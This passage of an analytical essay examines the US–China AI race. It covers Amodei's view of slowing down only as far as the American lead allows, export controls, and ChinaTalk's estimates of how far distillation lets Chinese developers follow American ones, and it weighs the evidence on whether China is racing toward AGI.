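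Amodei accepts much of this argument. He wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", and told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he thinks American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed further.

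Amodei thinks the United States can give up part of its lead for the sake of safety, whereas Trump wants to keep all of it. Amodei also proposes tighter limits on exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and better protection against the theft of models, which he believes could widen the lead over the next three to five years.

He thinks agreements with China should be either easy to verify or narrow enough that cheating would not bring a decisive military advantage. For example, the two countries could ban certain dangerous uses or test models for the most serious risks. He is much less hopeful about an agreement to limit the overall speed of development, because the reward for breaking it could be enormous.

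The less harm a Chinese lead would do, the weaker the case for racing to prevent it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the grave danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to make those other factors irrelevant, we could not assume that the United States would still control it.

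Beijing rejected the calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt efforts to govern AI. In Qi's article, the trade researcher Zhou Mi attributed the American fear to a habit of expecting other countries to act as the United States would in their place. Global Times has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Compton did make this mistake in 1942, when he judged German progress on the atomic bomb by his own.

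Export controls may widen the American lead and give the United States time to slow down, but they also make an agreement with China harder because they give Chinese officials a reason to treat talk of safety as a way of holding their country back. Amodei could still be right to want both the controls and an agreement, but he would have to show that the extra lead matters more than the trust lost.

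After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue about the technology. Amodei welcomed the channel. It could let each country learn sooner that the other has had a serious accident, though it doesn't limit how fast anyone builds AI. Learning of accidents sooner matters because the companies' own accidents preceded three of the four slowdowns of 2026.

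### How much Chinese developers gain by following

Amodei's rule about spending the lead assumes that China would keep going at about the same speed if American companies slowed down. In December 2026, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, questioned this assumption. The article estimated that Chinese developers were 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work.

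Developers who are a few months behind have been compared to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader, who takes the wind. They can train their own models on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. They can also copy methods that others have already tested, buy older training data at a much lower price, read published research, or steal secrets.

The estimate combines two sets of figures. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. Figures from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, suggest how large the gap would be if Chinese companies weren't following American ones. The institute estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies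 rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage alone should give a lead of about 13 months. The institute thinks distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch observes.

Suppose the United States slowed down enough to reach each new level of capability six months late. If Chinese developers kept to their present schedule, a 6.5-month gap would shrink to about two weeks. If they could no longer gain from following American developers, their own computing power would put them 13 months behind the original American schedule, or seven months behind the delayed one. The real result would probably lie between the two, because they could still learn from models that American companies had already released.

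The effect also depends on how the United States slows down. If companies only delay the release of finished models, their own research continues while Chinese developers have less to copy, so the author expects the true gap to last and perhaps grow. But such delays don't slow the growth of capabilities inside American companies, so they do little about dangers that arise during training.

Limiting the computing power of American companies would slow that growth but also reduce their lead. The reduction may be smaller than it sounds, because each step forward takes several times as much computing power as the one before. An advantage of 16 to 1 is four doublings. If each doubling adds the same amount of time to the lead, giving up half of their computing power would shorten American companies' 13-month lead by a little over three months.

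ChinaTalk estimates that about half of the lead that American computing power should provide disappears because Chinese developers can follow American ones. This is the most direct evidence against the claim that China would build the same systems at the same time regardless of what American companies do. Amodei wrote in September that not building AI may simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". If the estimate is right, building it quickly also helps those powers get it sooner.

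But the estimate is uncertain. Epoch dates models by their public release, and American companies often keep their best ones to themselves for months, so the author would add about two months to the lead. Evidence on distillation is scarce and comes partly from experiments by one Chinese company, DeepSeek. Other estimates vary considerably. Chinese developers might also make better use of each chip, and analysts cited by Kumari believe they have learned to. The ChinaTalk author doubts that this changes much, because companies with more computing power can run more experiments and can also borrow Chinese discoveries.

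American companies are also making themselves harder for competitors to follow. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data others harvest from its models by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. If the defences last, Chinese developers should fall further behind even if American companies don't slow down. An American slowdown would then hold Chinese developers back less, because they would already have lost most of the benefit of following American companies, but the larger lead would give those companies more room to slow down.

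The calculation covers what Chinese developers are able to do, not how their government would respond to an American slowdown. The government might spend much more, or it might feel less threatened and see less need to hurry. Nobody observed either response in 2026, because no American pause was long enough to leave Chinese developers short of new models to learn from.

### Does China want to be first?

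Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, questioned in 2025 whether China was racing towards AGI. If it is not, an American company that hurries to beat China to AGI may be repeating the mistake of the missile gap.

Some of what Chinese companies do fits his doubts. Qi quotes a JPMorgan analysis that describes China as "competing aggressively on cost, openness and distribution". According to figures Kumari cites from the measurement company Larridin, some Chinese models can handle about 75 per cent of the engineering tasks it tracks at roughly a fifth of the cost of American ones. Chinese open models, which anyone can download and adapt, made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face the year before. A company can win customers with cheap models that are good enough, without reaching AGI first.

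The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have both named AGI as a goal. Chinese models are also close to the best American ones on some measures, and the gap in the Stanford AI Index for 2026 is 2.7 per cent. The companies seem especially interested in systems that write software by themselves. In February, Anthropic traced 16 million exchanges with its models to Chinese distillation. About 13 million of them came from MiniMax, whose effort focused on this kind of programming. The ChinaTalk author points out that AI research is mostly software work, so a model that programs well can help build its successor.

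Copying these models does not prove that MiniMax is racing to AGI, because a company that wants to sell good programming tools would copy them too. We also can't infer what the Chinese government would do from the ambitions of a few companies. The government's aims matter most for whether it would accept an agreement to slow down. If it refused, how soon Chinese companies reached AGI would still depend heavily on their computing power and how much they could learn from American models.
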